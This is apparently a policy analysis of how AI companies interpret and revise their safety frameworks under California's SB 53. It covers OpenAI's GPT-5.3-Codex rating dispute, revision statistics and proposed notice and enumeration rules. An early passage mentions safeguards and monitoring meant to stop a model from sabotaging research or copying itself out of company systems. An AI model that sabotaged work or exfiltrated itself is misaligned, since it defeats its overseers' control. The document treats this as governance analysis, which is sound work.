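The first public dispute under California's law was about the meaning of an unrevised rule. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had rated that way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. The model had met the warning level on all three of the company's tests. In one, it completed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.

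Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards to stop the model from sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that California's new AI safety law obliged OpenAI to follow the framework. OpenAI had prepared safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users.

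OpenAI had written in a note in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that any internal use of such a model required these safeguards. It explained that it had meant they were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

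OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI came close, in its own system card, to admitting a breach.

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI applied a more lenient standard here than it had for cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that level. It had no robust test for autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model fell short. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since one of its earlier, less capable models had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

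Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. He suggested that OpenAI should have admitted it had not followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to delete the requirement in January, publish a justification within 30 days and release the same model with the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. SB 53 makes it legally safer to revise a promise than to interpret it loosely. This helps outsiders, because revisions are easier to see, but it does nothing to keep the promise strict.

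SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading, the company might have a defence for its public statements but not for the violation itself.

Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so the Midas Project cannot ask a court to decide. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Under that policy, the office could examine the complaint and drop it without the public learning how the office interprets the disputed rule.

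Legislators may change the law before a court interprets it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The breach at Hugging Face that summer had fallen outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic damage.

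### How an unchallenged interpretation becomes a precedent

If nobody brings a case, OpenAI's interpretation will apply in practice. When its next model reaches High in cybersecurity, its staff can follow the February note without reopening the argument. An Attorney General who objected then would have to explain why the state had tolerated the same reading before. Under the law's test for statements, OpenAI could also more easily defend a later claim of compliance as reasonable if it had published the same interpretation earlier and the state had not disputed it.

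The interpretation also makes the rule less clear. Anyone who reads a system card can see whether OpenAI has rated a model High, but OpenAI itself could not robustly test whether a model also has long-range autonomy. The company therefore has more room for judgement each time the rule comes up. Other companies could conclude that they, too, can use the document accompanying a release to decide what an awkward rule means.

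None of this binds the state, because an Attorney General's inaction is not a ruling. A later Attorney General could sue over the same conduct by a different model. Under Schauer's demanding test, the February note has force as a precedent only if it changes a later decision, and OpenAI might have read its rule narrowly every time even without the note. In August, OpenAI let some Astra work continue despite a rule that called for a halt. That is consistent with a habit of flexible interpretation, but it concerned a different rule, and the security breach gave OpenAI other reasons for the decision.

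OpenAI promised in the note to clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework. Ten months later it does not appear to have published a new version, so anyone who reads only the framework still finds the ambiguous wording. An opinion from the Attorney General on what the rule required would help even if the state did not sue, because companies and their critics would know the rule before the next release.

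### Vaguer promises and separate documents

A company that can be sued over a promise has a reason to make the promise vague. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state would win 90 percent of cases over a missed numerical limit but only 30 percent of cases over whether a risk was "acceptable". A company facing the maximum fine would save an average of $600,000 per case by removing the number. That amount is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue, but removing the number would also make a trial that exposed the company's internal emails less likely.

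xAI's change in June 2026 from numerical limits to "acceptable" risk fits this pattern. However, Google DeepMind removed the "2x" from its threshold for AI research on 22 September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. Companies evidently had other reasons to prefer vague thresholds, including real doubt about where the danger begins.

A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a stricter promise. Microsoft, citing its regulatory obligations, went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, the longest interval that California and the European code allow.

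Companies can also put their legal obligations and their voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Williams and Freund describe the framework as separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy and intended to meet the company's statutory obligations. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework.

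There is a good reason for the arrangement. If every published goal were enforceable, cautious lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones, and Anthropic might not have published a Roadmap with dates it could miss. But the arrangement also lets a company drop a promise from its voluntary policy and argue that it owes nobody a justification because its legal framework has not changed.

That argument might not succeed in California. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a voluntary policy could qualify whatever the company calls it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A company that quietly ignored its voluntary policy while still advertising it could therefore break the law.

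So far, Anthropic's compliance document has followed changes to its voluntary policy rather than prevented them. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026 and revised the compliance document six days later. It rewrote its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July, then changed the compliance document on 24 July to match. The March changelog entry shows how little an explanation can contain. Anthropic wrote that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but did not say whether the tiers became stricter. Readers cannot check because, as Zhu found, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the document.

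Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy called for plans to audit Anthropic's security, which the company expected to include periodic independent testing by well-known specialists. Version 3.0 left this out. The nearest equivalent is in the compliance document, which states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. California can enforce that statement, but it commits Anthropic to much less than version 2.2 did.

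### Were companies more open after the law took effect?

Zhu compared revisions from before and after 1 January 2026, including only those for which the company had published some account of its changes. Companies failed to fully announce 92 of 153 material changes before that date (60 percent) and 160 of 239 after it (67 percent). The share they did not announce at all rose from 23 to 35 percent. Companies were therefore no more open about their changes after the duty to publish a justification took effect.

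The comparison cannot show that the law made companies less open, because it covers only three revisions before the law and five after it, mostly from different companies. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and most of the increase disappears when only those two are compared. Zhu's counts for them are 68 of 111 changes before the law (61 percent) and 71 of 113 after it (63 percent). Anthropic became less open, while Google DeepMind became more open.

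The date is an imprecise dividing line because European obligations for new models had begun in August 2025, and companies knew from September what California would require. Companies may also have thought a general explanation was enough, since a justification need only give the reasons for a change.

xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 is a more direct test of whether companies follow the new rule, although Zhu's comparison excludes it. He counted 44 material changes and, in September, had found no account of any of them. California's deadline for a justification would have been 30 July. xAI may have published one that he missed, or it may believe that none of the changes was material, though it had replaced its last numerical limits. Otherwise it appears to have missed the deadline.

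### Making weaker rules harder to adopt unnoticed

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require companies to list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. It would help most with hidden exceptions, which did the most damage to expectations in the earlier example with invented numbers. Anthropic would have had to list 86 changes for version 3.0, which is little work for a company that had spent a year on the revision. The duty also seems workable because the AI models that checked Zhu's coding agreed closely with him on which changes were material and on their direction.

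A company could place an important change among dozens of minor ones in a long list. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking companies to put the most important changes at the top. Even a truthful list does not prevent a company from weakening its commitments.

Redlines take even less work to produce, because software can generate them, but readers have to interpret the edits themselves. Six of the fifteen passages marked in Anthropic's redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 had only editorial changes, and Anthropic published nothing that gave the direction of two of the five material changes. After a complete rewrite, a redline would mark nearly everything and help very little. Redlines therefore suit small revisions, and a list is more useful for large ones.

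Both measures tell outsiders about a change that the company has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued for a norm against substantially weakening a policy just as the company is about to apply it. He thinks part of the purpose of publishing a policy is to let people comment and press for improvements, which they cannot do if the change comes days before a launch. He accepts that a reasonable company may sometimes need to make such a change, but thinks others should regard it as somewhat bad by default, especially without a good explanation.

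The main objection is that a company often understands a risk best just before it must decide, so a late change may be an honest correction. But outsiders usually can't tell an honest late change from a convenient one, which is a reason to expect the company to justify it. This norm takes little effort and needs no regulator, but it works only if critics treat late changes more severely than early ones.

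A notice period would turn the norm into a rule. California could reverse its 30-day deadline, so that a company had to publish a weaker commitment at least 30 days before relying on it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Under a notice rule, it would have had to meet the old standard, postpone the launch by about three weeks or admit to an exception. If OpenAI had proposed an amendment to its halting rule on 7 August 2026, it could have resumed its largest run on 6 September, nine days later than it did. It could then have released Astra three days late.

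Those delays seem tolerable, but a delay in changing a dangerous rule could be worse. A duty to stop all work on a model, for instance, might prevent staff from testing its safeguards. Companies would need a way to make urgent corrections, and they should be free to strengthen a commitment immediately. In Zhu's collection, 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments both strengthened and weakened them, which makes them hard to classify. Treating these as weakenings, as he does, would at least stop a company from avoiding the notice period by adding a small improvement to a large concession.

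Outside approval addresses a different weakness, which is that companies grant their own exceptions. An outside reviewer would decide whether a waiver was justified and what the company should give up in return. The experience of lenders and European finance ministers suggests that how well this works depends largely on what the reviewer stands to lose. A lenient reviewer may approve almost anything, while a cautious one might refuse a sensible change and lock in a poor rule. The reviewer would also need access to confidential information about models and security, and might act too slowly in an emergency.

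An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to reduce opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three stronger proposals in Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require official approval before a company released an advanced model, so loosening its own framework would no longer be enough to allow a release. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so the state rules on revisions would probably remain in force.

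An expiry date can keep a temporary exception from becoming normal. A waiver would end on a stated day unless the company publicly renewed it with fresh reasons, and the annual review that the laws already require would be a convenient time to decide on renewal. Expiry dates may not be enough if renewal becomes routine, since the carmakers came to expect each new postponement. They also suit waivers better than corrections to a rule. If Anthropic's longer testing interval had lapsed after a year, the company would have returned to a three-month schedule that it believed made its tests worse.

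Making rules harder to change can also affect what companies promise and how they apply those promises. A company that expects to be stuck with a commitment may choose an easier one at the start. Once it has made a strict commitment, it has more reason to decide that a model has not reached the threshold, a pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. It may also reinterpret the text instead of revising it, because interpretations need no notice, list or approval. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-5.3-Codex, at a time when a revision required only a published justification. Rules on revisions should therefore cover interpretations too, for example by requiring a company to publish both the old and new readings of a commitment before relying on the new one.
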